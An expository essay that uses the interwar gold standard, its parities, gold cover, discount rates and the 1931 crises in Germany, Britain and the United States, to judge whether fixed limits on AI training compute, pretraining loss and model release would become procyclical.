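# The interwar gold standard as a lesson for rules on AI compute and release

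## How the gold standard worked and which AI rules are compared with it

The gold standard was a monetary system in which the law defined a country's currency as a fixed weight of gold, and the central bank or treasury exchanged one for the other on demand. Most large economies used it from the late nineteenth century until 1914, gave it up during the First World War, rebuilt it in the 1920s and left it again in the 1930s. The second, shorter period, known as the interwar gold standard, overlapped with the Great Depression. Many economists hold that it deepened the Depression because countries losing gold had to tighten credit while output and prices were already falling.

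The history bears on AI because fixed numerical limits are now under discussion there too. In November and December 2026, a California state senator and senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, each proposed some limit on how fast companies may advance AI. But the pace of AI progress can change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, using a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The measure fell (an improvement) by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A limit that regulators chose in 2025 would have applied to quite different conditions within a year.

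### Parity, convertibility and gold cover

A currency's parity was the fixed amount of gold for which it could be exchanged. In the United States, an ounce of gold was worth 20.67 dollars, a price Congress had set in the 1830s. Britain's parity was about £4.25 an ounce. These parities determined the exchange rate between the two currencies. Since 20.67 dollars and £4.25 both bought an ounce, a pound was worth about 4.87 dollars.

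Convertibility, the right to exchange currency for gold at a fixed price, enforced parity. If the pound slipped to 4.80 dollars in New York, a dealer could buy pounds there, exchange them for gold at the Bank of England, ship the gold across the Atlantic and sell it at 4.87 dollars for each pound exchanged, less freight and insurance. Dealers would do this as long as it was profitable, which kept the market rate within about one per cent of parity but also drained gold from the country with the weaker currency. Ordinary people played little part because from 1925 the Bank of England sold gold only in bars of about 400 ounces, worth some £1,700 each.

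Gold cover was the minimum gold a central bank had to hold against the money it issued. American law required the Federal Reserve Banks, the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, to hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of their notes in circulation. A bank at this minimum that lost $40 million of gold therefore had to withdraw $100 million of notes. From 1928 the Bank of England could issue £260 million of notes against securities but had to back every further pound with a pound's worth of gold, so at the limit a loss of gold reduced the note issue by the same amount. Central banks normally held more gold than the minimum, so they could lose some without having to withdraw money. Once this excess ran out, any further loss meant less money in circulation unless the authorities suspended the requirement.

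The older system broke down in 1914, when the war led the European belligerents to stop paying out gold. Britain did this more by making withdrawals difficult than by changing the law. It returned to gold in April 1925 at its pre-war parity. France stabilised the franc in 1926 and gave it a legal parity in 1928, at about a fifth of its old value. Britain left gold again in September 1931, the United States in the spring of 1933 (with a new parity of 35 dollars an ounce from January 1934), and France, Switzerland and the Netherlands in the autumn of 1936.

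### The discount rate and its calendar

A central bank that was losing gold had one main tool, the discount rate, which was the interest rate at which it lent to banks. In Britain this was called Bank Rate. When the Bank of England raised it, other interest rates in London tended to follow. Foreign investors then moved money to London to earn the higher return, which stopped or reversed the outflow of gold fairly quickly. More slowly, the higher rates reduced borrowing, spending and imports, and pushed prices down.

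Keynes and others wrote of the "rules of the game", under which a central bank tightened credit when gold flowed out and eased it when gold flowed in. These rules were customs that no treaty contained. In practice, they put more pressure on a country losing gold, which would eventually reach the minimum reserve required to back its currency, than on a country gaining gold, which could let it accumulate.

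Fixed parities also tied one country's decisions to another's. Eichengreen (2002), an economic historian who helped establish the case against the gold standard, explains how in the lecture *Still Fettered After All These Years*. With exchange rates fixed and money free to cross borders, a rise in American interest rates pulled funds towards New York. Central banks elsewhere had to raise their own discount rates or lose reserves.

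The law fixed parity, but central banks could change their discount rates and followed no monthly schedule in doing so. According to the Bank of England's own history of its Court of Directors, the board that governed it, the Court agreed in 1844 to fix the rate every week and let the Governor change it at once if necessary. In July 1923, a minister told Parliament that the directors fixed the rate "from time to time" at their weekly meeting (Hansard, 1923).

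The Bank of England met weekly but changed its rate at irregular intervals. In January 1908 it cut the rate from 7 to 6, then 5, then 4 per cent in about three weeks, according to *25 YEARS AGO*, a column in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion. Another newspaper item, *BANK OF ENGLAND*, reports that the rate stayed at 2 per cent for more than 30 months, from February 1894 to September 1896. Changes were just as irregular in the interwar years. On 26 September 1929 the Bank's Court raised the rate from 5½ to 6½ per cent, the first change since 7 February. The wire report *DECISION WELCOMED* attributed the rise to the continued outflow of gold, which was nearly £3.5 million that week.

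The American arrangement was looser still. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 let each Reserve Bank set its own discount rate from time to time, subject to review by the Federal Reserve Board. The New York bank raised its discount rate to 5 per cent in July 1928, left it there for almost thirteen months, raised it to 6 per cent in August 1929 and cut it twice in the first half of November. Congress did not require the banks to set rates at a regular interval until the Banking Act of 1935, which made it fourteen days.

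The gold standard's rigidity came from the parity and the gold cover. The discount rate could change on any day, but when gold was leaving, the only safe move was to raise it. According to the Bank of England's history, the duty to maintain parity limited the Court's discretion. More frequent meetings would not have given the Court more choice. Similarly, an AI regulator may review one number every month and still have no freedom if a second, fixed number determines the decision.

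### The AI rules

Most of the AI rules compared with the gold standard depend on some measure of computing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model, which is 10^25 or more for the largest models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, regulators like this measure because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, suited to identifying models that deserve a closer look.

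Five kinds of rule enter the comparison with gold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, which MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) described shortly before the governor's decision.
- A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing that may go to improving frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe one in a California bill of December 2026.
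- A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve other models; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests 60 to 90 days to begin with, in a passage that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes.
- A limit on pretraining loss would commit developers not to train models that predict text better than an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes on behalf of greater coordination among companies.
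- A release rule sets conditions that a model must meet before its developer may offer it to the public, or lets a government block the release.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so; a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still produce a more capable model.

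Loss is also harder to compare between companies than gold was between countries, because an ounce of gold was the same in London and New York and an assayer could check it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a naive comparison makes Anthropic's models look closer to any given limit. This seems fixable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company. They worry more that a company could deliberately get a score that makes its model look worse than it is, a worry central bankers did not have about gold.

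No published work appears to compare these rules with the gold standard. The closest work compares AI limits with other regulated quantities. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for such runs, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. He also compares his proposal with bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and raise similar problems of measurement and evasion.

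Carbon is in some ways the easier precedent, because European regulators could change the cap without destroying the scheme. They issued too many permits at first, prices crashed, and they later tightened the cap. A gold parity, however, was valuable because people expected it not to change. Anyone who expected a devaluation had good reason to demand gold beforehand, and enough such people could bring the devaluation about. Christoph cautions against pushing the carbon analogy too far, since "compute is not harm". The same caution applies to gold, but gold offers a case in which governments kept a number for years while conditions changed and it fit them less well.

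### When a rule makes trouble worse

A procyclical rule tightens or loosens in a way that makes a disturbance worse. Unemployment insurance does the opposite in a slump, because payments rise as people lose their jobs. A gold rule worsened a slump wherever a country was losing gold while its output fell, as in the countries whose central banks raised rates in 1931.

The gold standard's rules tied monetary policy to a country's gold reserves, and only indirectly to the state of its economy. A slump could even bring gold in if people bought fewer imports. Such a country did not have to tighten, so the rule was procyclical only for countries that were losing reserves or feared they soon would.

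Whether a rule is procyclical depends on whether a stricter rule makes the disturbance larger or smaller, and on whether the rule becomes stricter or slacker as the disturbance grows. Tighter credit makes a slump worse, so a monetary rule is procyclical if it tightens credit as the slump deepens. Most AI limits address a surge in capabilities beyond what developers and governments can test and monitor. A stricter limit makes that surge smaller, so an AI rule is procyclical if it becomes slacker, in effect, as progress speeds up.

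The gold standard did its damage by tightening at the wrong time. For AI, a closer counterpart than an overly strict limit would be one that stays the same on paper but restricts less just when the people who wrote it most wanted it to hold. An overly strict limit may delay useful work in medicine or security. That harm comes from strictness and has to be weighed against the risk avoided, but the test for procyclicality does not detect it.

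The case for learning from gold can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Rigid gold rules amplified the slump.
2. Fixed AI rules share the feature that did so.
3. A more responsive rule would do better.

The historical claim has the most support. Eichengreen describes a near-consensus that monetary policy mistakes and the international monetary system both contributed to the Depression, in proportions that varied by country. In this account, policy mistakes are a major part of how the Depression began in the United States, and international monetary instability matters most elsewhere. He also reports that economists have disputed nearly every part of this account. The claim is safer for a country short of gold than for the world as a whole.

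The claim about AI rules is weaker, because several of the proposals are, on paper, much less fixed than parity was. The California bill, SB 27, does not yet set the size of its research compute cap or the length of its waiting period. Its limits would begin on 1 April 2027, and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a state office would adjust the caps every quarter. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. *Training Compute Thresholds* urges regulators to update their thresholds as the technology changes. But a power to revise rules has little effect if nobody uses it. Governments could leave gold, and eventually did, but Eichengreen and Temin (2000), in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, argue that a shared "mentality of the gold standard" kept political leaders and central bankers attached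 to it as the Depression worsened, until mass politics defeated it.

Even if both of the other claims were true, they would not by themselves justify a more responsive rule, because somebody has to read the signals and respond in the right direction. The Federal Reserve had considerable freedom to act, but used it badly according to Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whose account Eichengreen summarises. In their account, it raised rates in 1928 and 1929 out of concern about stock market speculation, then did too little as output fell.

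## How gold losses forced tight money and falling prices

A country short of gold had less freedom than the Federal Reserve had in 1929. When investors exchanged its currency for gold, its central bank had to protect its remaining gold, usually by tightening credit. Tighter credit lowered spending and prices, which made it harder for borrowers to repay their banks. Bank failures then gave investors another reason to take out gold. *Who Anticipated the Great Depression?* (Irwin, 2014) describes broadly this sequence as the consensus view among economic historians.

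Irwin also shows that Gustav Cassel, a Swedish economist famous at the time, warned in 1920 that a return to the old gold cover requirements would push prices down. The price of gold was fixed, so if many central banks wanted more gold at once, the prices of everything else had to fall. A year later Cassel added that deflation would make debts heavier, raise unemployment because wages were slow to fall, and endanger banks.

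### From lost gold to less money

Gold left a country when it could not pay for its imports with exports and foreign loans, when interest rates were higher elsewhere, or when people feared that its parity would not last. Much of the gold went to France. *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991) reports that the French share of the gold held by 24 countries rose from about 15 per cent in 1928 to 32 per cent in 1932, while the American share stayed above 40 per cent. The French gains therefore meant losses for countries such as Germany, Japan and Britain.

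A central bank's reserve ratio was the gold it held divided by the money it had issued, and the gold cover was the lowest ratio the law allowed. Suppose a central bank with a gold cover of 40 per cent holds 40 units of gold and has issued 100 units of notes. A foreign investor exchanges 10 units of notes for 10 of gold. The bank now has 30 units of gold against 90 of notes, a ratio of 33 per cent. Since 30 units of gold can back only 75 of notes (30 divided by 0.4), the bank has to withdraw 15 more. The loss of 10 units of gold has removed 25 units of money, 10 through the exchange and 15 because of the gold cover.

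A bank that starts above the minimum, with 60 units of gold against 100 of notes, can lose 33 units of gold before its ratio falls to 40 per cent, as long as the notes it takes in stay out of circulation. If it lends them out again to keep the money supply at 100, it reaches the minimum after losing only 20. A central bank that tried to shield its economy from the loss of gold therefore reached the minimum sooner.

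Central banks had little gold to spare to begin with. According to Bernanke and James, 41 countries held $9.4 billion of gold in 1929, but only about $2.2 billion of it was above the legal minimum. In practice central banks could spend even less, because they and the markets became very worried once reserves came within 10 per cent of the minimum.

Commercial banks could multiply the effect. Bernanke (1994), in *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression*, breaks a country's money supply into five parts:

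Money = (money ÷ base) × (base ÷ reserves) × (reserves ÷ gold) × price of gold × quantity of gold

Money here means notes and coins held by the public plus deposits at commercial banks. The base is notes and coins plus the commercial banks' own reserves. The central bank's reserves include gold and foreign currencies convertible into gold. In the United States, money was close to four times the base in 1929. If that ratio had held, and a loss of 10 units of gold had cut the base by 25 units, money would have fallen by 100 units. This is an extreme case, because the Federal Reserve held more than its legal minimum of reserves.

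The world's stock of monetary gold kept growing through the 1930s, so Bernanke attributes the fall in money entirely to the three ratios. The first fell because depositors withdrew cash and banks held more in reserve. The second fell because central banks tried to hold more gold behind each unit of money, and the third fell because they exchanged foreign currencies for gold.

### How a higher discount rate reached prices and banks

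Central banks usually raised their discount rates before their gold reserves fell to the legal minimum. A higher rate attracted foreign money, but it also made borrowing more expensive for commercial banks, so they lent less or called in loans. Firms with less credit cut their orders and staff, and sellers competing for fewer customers cut their prices. Most of the important central banks in continental Europe had few other tools. Bernanke and James explain that laws passed in the 1920s to prevent another inflation prohibited or severely restricted their buying and selling of government securities.

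Higher rates were the wrong response to a weak banking system. Bernanke notes that a banking crisis seemed to require easy money and a currency crisis tight money, so a central bank facing both could do little short of abandoning parity. The standard advice came from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer on central banking, who recommended a high discount rate when foreigners were taking gold (an external drain) and free lending when a country's own depositors were taking cash (an internal drain). A central bank could do both at once if it had plenty of gold, but not if its reserves were already at the minimum, because free lending put more notes into circulation and those notes had to be backed by gold.

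### Germany, June to September 1931

Germany was already deep in depression when its crisis came. Ferguson and Temin (2001) report in *Made in Germany* that industrial production had fallen to three quarters of its 1928 level and unemployment had passed 30 per cent by the end of 1930. In late May 1931 the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, still held gold and foreign currency worth more than 60 per cent of its notes, against a legal minimum of 40 per cent.

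On 6 June 1931 the German government announced severe budget cuts and declared that Germany had paid all the war reparations it could. Foreign and German holders of marks took this as a sign that other payments might stop too. The outflow had already begun. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology *June 1931* records that the Reichsbank paid out 164 million marks in gold and foreign currency in the first days of the month. By 13 June the Reichsbank had raised its discount rate from 5 to 7 per cent. *Higher Discount Rate*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past, put withdrawals since the start of June at about £25 million.

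The run paused on 16 June, when the political parties decided not to overturn the budget. It resumed as news spread of losses at Nordwolle, a large textile company. The losses threatened the Danatbank, one of the biggest banks in Germany, which would normally have turned to the Reichsbank for help. But the Reichsbank was now close to its legal minimum and could not lend freely. The Danatbank collapsed on 13 July, and the government closed every bank for the next two days, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1931*.

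The Reichsbank's discount rate reached 15 per cent on 1 August 1931 and came down to 8 per cent by 2 September. According to the September report of the Austrian Institut für Konjunkturforschung (1931), German firms wanted to borrow at home to replace the credits that foreign lenders had withdrawn. The Reichsbank raised the rate that high to discourage this, because the extra lending would have seriously threatened its gold cover. Even after the rate had come down, the reserve ratio was only about 40.7 per cent.

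Economists disagree about what set off the run. Ferguson and Temin blame politics and the budget, noting that deposits at the large Berlin banks held steady until the end of May, well after Austria's largest bank failed. In *The German Twin Crisis of 1931*, Schnabel (2004) finds that the runs on the currency and the banks had independent causes: political shocks hurt the currency, and banks that expected a rescue took excessive risks. She concludes that the two runs reinforced each other. On either account the gold standard did not start the German crisis, but it did limit what the Reichsbank could do for the banks once the crisis had begun.

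### Britain, July to September 1931

Germany's crisis froze British short-term loans there, and rumours spread about London merchant banks that had lent heavily in Germany and Hungary. Foreigners began to withdraw money from London. The Bank of England raised Bank Rate from 2½ to 3½ per cent on 23 July and to 4½ per cent a week later. More than £200 million left between the middle of July and 20 September. The authorities met the withdrawals with gold, foreign currency and loans from New York and Paris.

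On 21 September Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold. The Bank of England raised Bank Rate to 6 per cent the same day and kept it there until February 1932, when it cut the rate to 5 per cent. Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *The Course of Money, Income, Prices, Velocity, and Interest Rates*, attribute the delay in cutting the rate to the weakness of the pound. The Bank chose to make this last and largest rise even though it no longer had a parity to defend, because officials still wanted to limit the fall in the exchange rate.

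### The United States, September 1931 to January 1932

Investors now wondered whether the dollar would follow the pound off gold. Central banks and private holders in France, Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold. Friedman and Schwartz put the fall in the American gold stock at $275 million in the second half of September and a further $450 million in October. Together, these losses were about 15 per cent of the stock, which had just reached a record of more than $4.7 billion.

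The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had kept its discount rate at 1½ per cent since May. It raised the rate to 2½ per cent on 9 October and 3½ per cent on 16 October, the sharpest rise in so short a time in the system's history. Time magazine reported that month that the Federal Reserve's reserve ratio had fallen from 78.4 per cent before Britain left gold to 61.8 per cent. That was still well above the legal minimum of 40 per cent.

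As a defence of gold the rise succeeded. The outflow stopped within two weeks, and the gold stock grew again until late December. The banks fared much worse:

- 305 banks failed in September and 522 in October, according to *US Financial Crisis 1931*, a teaching case.
- Another 875 failed from November to January, which brought the total since August to 1,860, according to Friedman and Schwartz.
- Total bank deposits fell by 17 per cent over those six months.
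- The money stock fell by 12 per cent between August and January, an annual rate of 31 per cent and the fastest fall in any comparable period on record.

The timing does not prove that the higher discount rate caused all this. Bank failures had already risen in August and September, before New York acted, and depositors had other reasons for alarm. Friedman and Schwartz argue that the rate increase made matters worse because the Federal Reserve did not also buy government securities, which would have replaced the cash and gold banks were losing. Engemann notes in *Banking Panics of 1931-33* that the Federal Reserve began buying on a large scale in April 1932.

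The slump deepened in the meantime. American national income, adjusted for prices, fell by 9 per cent from 1930 to 1931 and by 18 per cent the next year. Industrial production fell by about 21 per cent in 1932 in both the United States and Germany, according to Bernanke and James's growth rates.

### Free gold

American law added a second constraint. Besides the gold cover of 40 per cent, the Federal Reserve had to hold collateral for the other 60 per cent of its notes, in either gold or "eligible paper". Eligible paper meant mainly short-term business loans passed on by commercial banks, the Federal Reserve's own loans to those banks, and certain trade bills. Government bonds that the Federal Reserve had bought did not count. If it was short of eligible paper, it had to pledge extra gold. Free gold was what remained after both requirements. (Bankers also used the term more loosely for any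 gold above the 40 per cent, as Richardson, Komai and Gou, in *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, do.)

For example, suppose the Federal Reserve has issued 100 units of notes and holds 80 units of gold and 35 of eligible paper. It needs 40 units of gold as cover and another 60 units of collateral, which can be eligible paper or gold. Its eligible paper supplies 35 of those 60, so gold must supply the other 25. That leaves only 15 units of free gold, although the Federal Reserve holds twice the minimum gold cover.

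Now suppose the central bank buys 10 units of government bonds to help the banks, and the banks use the money to repay their loans from it. Its eligible paper falls to 25, so it has to pledge 10 more units of gold, and its free gold falls to 5. It now has little room to ease credit further.

Bank borrowing had the opposite effect on collateral. If banks borrow 10 units to pay for gold that is leaving the country, the Federal Reserve's gold falls to 70, but its eligible paper rises to 45. The Federal Reserve can use the extra paper to replace 10 units of pledged gold, so free gold stays at 15. Something similar happened in 1931. Friedman and Schwartz (1965) report in *Alternative Policies* that gold above the 40 per cent minimum fell from $1.9 billion on 16 September to $1.1 billion on 21 October, while free gold stayed at a little over $0.8 billion.

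Emanuel Goldenweiser, the Federal Reserve's research director at the time, later blamed the collateral law for the Federal Reserve's failure to buy more bonds, but Friedman and Schwartz disagree. In August 1931 an internal memorandum estimated that buying $300 million of bonds would use up about $137 million of free gold. Free gold may have fallen to $400 million early in 1932, but at that rate it would still have allowed purchases of almost $900 million. Congress removed the constraint on 27 February 1932 by letting government bonds serve as collateral. The law did limit bond purchases, but it seems to have had little influence on what the Federal Reserve did in 1931.

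### Why falling prices hurt

Deflation would have done much less harm if every price, wage and debt had fallen together, but interest and debts were fixed in money terms and wages adjusted slowly.

The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus inflation. When prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a loan at 5 per cent costs 3 per cent in real terms. When prices fall, inflation is negative, so the real rate is higher than the nominal rate. The table combines central bank discount rates with the full-year change in wholesale prices, calculated from the figures in Bernanke and James.

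| Country and date | Discount rate | Change in wholesale prices over the year | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, summer 1931 | 1.5% | −16% | 17.5% |
| United States, late October 1931 | 3.5% | −16% | 19.5% |
| Germany, late June 1931 | 7% | −11% | 18% |
| Germany, 1 August 1931 | 15% | −11% | 26% |
| United States, spring 1932 | 3% | −11% | 14% |
| Britain, late February 1932 | 5% | −4% | 9% |

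Even the American discount rate of 1½ per cent, which looked very low, was high in real terms because prices were falling. These figures are rough, since firms paid more than the discount rate and wholesale prices fell faster than the cost of living.

A more serious objection to relying on them is that firms decide whether to borrow based on the prices they expect, and they may not have expected such a fall. Irwin cites several studies finding that the deflation surprised most people. Bernanke and James observe that safe investments paid similar nominal returns in countries on and off gold in 1932, even though price changes differed so much that real returns were 11 or 12 percentage points apart. Investors who had foreseen this would probably have demanded different nominal returns. High real rates may therefore have deterred less new borrowing than the table suggests.

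The unexpected fall in prices made existing debts harder to repay. Suppose a farmer owes 100 dollars and wheat sells for a dollar a bushel, so he has to sell 100 bushels to repay the debt. If prices fall by 25 per cent, wheat sells for 75 cents and he has to sell about 133 bushels. The general price level in the United States fell by about 25 per cent between 1929 and 1933.

A lender who gets the full 100 dollars back gains what the farmer loses. But many borrowers could not pay, which is one reason the economy as a whole suffered. Suppose a firm has assets worth 120 dollars and owes its bank 100, and the bank owes its depositors 90. If the firm's assets lose a quarter of their value, they are worth 90 and the firm is insolvent. The bank can recover at most 90 of its loan, which wipes out its capital of 10. Depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money before others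 do.

Economists call this process debt deflation. Bernanke and James say it can do damage well before anyone goes bankrupt, because a firm worried about its debts may lay off workers or cancel investment, and banks have more reason to refuse it credit. They report that close to half of the outstanding debts of American small businesses, farmers, mortgage borrowers, and state and local governments were typically in default. They found little systematic data for other countries, so they could not measure debt deflation directly.

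Falling prices raised the cost of labour in a similar way. If a firm's prices fall by 25 per cent and its wages do not change, each hour of work costs a third more relative to what the firm sells, so the firm has reason to employ fewer people. In Bernanke and James's data for the countries that left gold in 1931, hourly wages rose relative to wholesale prices by roughly 15 per cent in 1930 and 12 per cent in 1931.

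The evidence that rising real wages caused the unemployment is mixed. Measured against manufacturing prices, wages rose 13 per cent in the United States between 1929 and 1931 but only 2 per cent in Germany, which probably had the worst unemployment of any major country. Bernanke considers it unresolved why wages did not fall faster when so many people were out of work.

### Which steps the law required

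The written rules on parity and gold cover did not change, but they allowed less money as gold left. The table shows how the test for a procyclical rule applies to each step at which a government or central bank acted.

| Step | Did it tighten credit as the slump deepened? | What the law required | What officials chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying out gold | Yes, when the slump made investors fear for parity | Exchange currency for gold at parity | Whether to keep parity |
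| Reducing the money supply | Yes, in countries losing gold | Withdraw notes once the gold cover was reached | Whether to replace lost money while above the minimum |
| Raising the discount rate | Yes, in all three countries in 1931 | No particular rate | When to raise it and how far |
| Pledging gold as collateral (United States) | Not when banks borrowed; it did limit bond purchases | Hold gold or eligible paper against all notes | Whether to buy bonds or trade bills, or encourage banks to borrow |
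| Helping failing banks | Yes, where the gold cover limited lending | No general duty to rescue them | Whether to lend, guarantee deposits or close banks |

Tight money led to falling prices, heavier debts and sticky wages, and these made bank failures and further gold losses more likely. These three effects do not appear because no gold rule prescribed them.

Gold losses can explain tight money in the United States for only part of the period. Gold was flowing in until September 1931, so the law gave the Federal Reserve no reason to tighten before then, but it had done so anyway. Bernanke calculates that the American monetary base fell by about 6 per cent between June 1928 and June 1930, although gold reserves grew by more than 10 per cent. The law did not prevent this because it set no maximum for gold reserves.

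In the summer of 1931 the Reichsbank had very little choice as long as Germany kept its parity and its gold cover, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had considerably more that October. Friedman and Schwartz note that the Federal Reserve had offset gold losses in the 1920s by easing credit, and that even at the lowest point in October 1931 it held over $1 billion more gold than the law required. It could also legally suspend the requirement at negligible cost. They found no sign in the internal records that officials seriously considered low discount rates, and describe the rise in rates as closer to "a conditioned reflex" than a considered decision. The Federal Reserve Board finally suspended the gold requirement on 3 March 1933, a day before the Reserve Banks themselves closed.

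## Whether the rule or its operators deepened the Depression

Governments left the gold standard at different times between 1929 and 1936, so economists can test how much harm it did. If its rules deepened the Depression, countries that left early should have recovered sooner than similar countries that stayed, and most of the evidence indicates that they did. Economists disagree more about how much of the harm came from the rules and how much from the people who ran them, especially in the United States and France, which had more gold than they needed.

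### Recovery on and off gold

The classic comparison comes from Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*. They took ten European countries and compared how much gold each currency was worth in 1935 with how far industrial production had recovered by then. They left out the United States because the Depression had largely begun there. With both measures set at 100 in 1929, the line that best fits the ten countries is:

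Industrial production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

France still had its old parity in 1935, so its currency stood at 100, and the formula gives production of 85, or 15 per cent below 1929. The pound had lost 41 per cent of its gold value and stood at 59, which gives British production of 113. The formula accounts for a little over half of the differences in production between countries. Belgium and Germany fit it poorly. Belgium devalued only in 1935 and had little time to benefit. Germany kept its official parity but restricted the movement of money abroad, which the two economists think worked much like a devaluation.

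Bernanke and James widened the comparison to 24 countries, using annual figures for 1930 to 1936. They counted a country as off gold once it devalued, stopped paying out gold or imposed exchange controls, which are limits on buying foreign currency. By that definition, 14 countries left in 1931, while France, the Netherlands and Poland were still on gold in 1936. The table shows the approximate average percentage change for these two groups in each year.

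| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 14 countries that left in 1931 | −5 | −12 | −7 | +8 | +13 | +10 |
| Industrial production, 3 countries still on gold in 1936 | −4 | −11 | −17 | +10 | +2 | 0 |
| Wholesale prices, 14 countries that left in 1931 | −13 | −12 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Wholesale prices, 3 countries still on gold in 1936 | −12 | −13 | −15 | −7 | −4 | −6 |

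Countries that left the gold standard and countries that stayed on it did about equally badly in 1930 and 1931. Over the next four years, production rose by about 27 per cent in the average country that had left and fell by about 5 per cent in the average country that had stayed.

In 1933, however, production grew slightly faster in the three gold countries, although their growth then almost stopped. The result also depends on how one classifies Germany, which imposed exchange controls in July 1931 but kept its parity. German production fell by another 24 per cent in 1932 and grew by 13, 27 and 16 per cent in the next three years. Counting Germany as a gold country would widen the gap between the groups in 1932 and narrow it afterwards.

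How badly a country suffered also depended on its banks. Bernanke and James estimate that a year of banking panic cut the growth of industrial production by more than 16 percentage points. They found virtually no serious panics in countries that had left gold, though most of these had also reformed their banks by then. But 13 of the 24 countries they studied avoided serious banking trouble, even though their prices had fallen almost as much in 1930 as prices in the other 11. In 1932 industrial production fell by 2 per cent in those 13 countries and by 16 per cent in the other 11. Canada, whose banks had many branches, had no bank failures, while the United States, with its many small local banks, had thousands.

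### How leaving gold helped

In the first year after leaving gold, countries do not seem to have recovered by creating more money. Notes and commercial bank deposits together fell by 7 per cent in 1932, both in the countries that had left gold in 1931 and in the three that stayed to the end, yet prices nearly stopped falling in the countries that had left. Bernanke and James suggest that people there expected prices to rise, and so held less money and spent more.

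Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2024), in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, tested this idea using monthly and quarterly figures for 27 countries. They fed the figures into the kind of forecasting model that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used until 2021. For each month, the model forecast inflation using only the figures available at the time. They then subtracted that forecast from the market interest rate to estimate the real interest rate as borrowers might have seen it.

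In the 11 countries that left gold on a clear date and have enough data, the real interest rate often rose at first, because several central banks had just raised their discount rates. Six months after departure, it was lower in all 11. After a year, it had fallen by an average of 8.4 percentage points outside the United States, and 7.8 points of that came from higher expected inflation. In the United States, it fell by 21 points.

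These forecasts also bear on whether people expected the deflation. In August 1931 the model predicted that British wholesale prices would fall by almost 11 per cent over the year to September 1932. If firms expected the same, high real interest rates would have discouraged them from borrowing. Nobody in 1931 had such a model, so Ellison and colleagues compared their estimates with prices in commodity futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery. The two moved together closely in Britain and France and less closely in Germany and Japan.

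Their evidence on production is thinner because they had usable monthly figures for only seven countries. On average, output declined mildly before countries left gold and picked up gradually afterwards, but Britain recovered slowly and Canadian production kept falling for a year. The American rebound was far larger than any other, and they warn against generalising from it. The American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), a short summary of the work, concludes that the monthly output figures leave the causal effect on production unclear.

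### Whether stronger countries simply left first

Countries did not leave gold at random. The governments that left early may also have been more willing to try other remedies, or their economies may have been about to recover anyway. If so, each of these comparisons would credit or blame gold for some effects that had other causes.

Eichengreen and Sachs gave three replies. Devaluation came before recovery in every country they studied, at least in annual data. Growth is also unlikely to have pushed countries off gold, because the faster-growing countries were gaining gold. And a government's attachment to parity depended largely on its country's experience in the 1920s. France went through several currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and neither its public nor its officials would consider another devaluation until 1936. Britain had returned to its pre-war parity without such crises, and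 hardly anyone there proposed going back to gold after the country left it in 1931.

Bernanke and James relied on much the same argument about national attitudes. In their figures for 1930 and 1931, the countries that left gold in 1931 had done slightly worse before leaving than the countries that stayed, so they do not look like the healthier group.

Ellison and colleagues used three methods. The simplest compares seven countries that left between September and December 1931 with ten that left after March 1933:

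- In the six months before September 1931, the average real interest rate was 16.8 per cent in the early group and 13.1 per cent in the late group.
- In the six months after December 1931, it was 10.2 per cent in the early group and 14.4 per cent in the late group.
- The early group's rate fell by 6.6 points while the late group's rose by 1.3, so the estimated effect of leaving is a fall of about 7.9 points.

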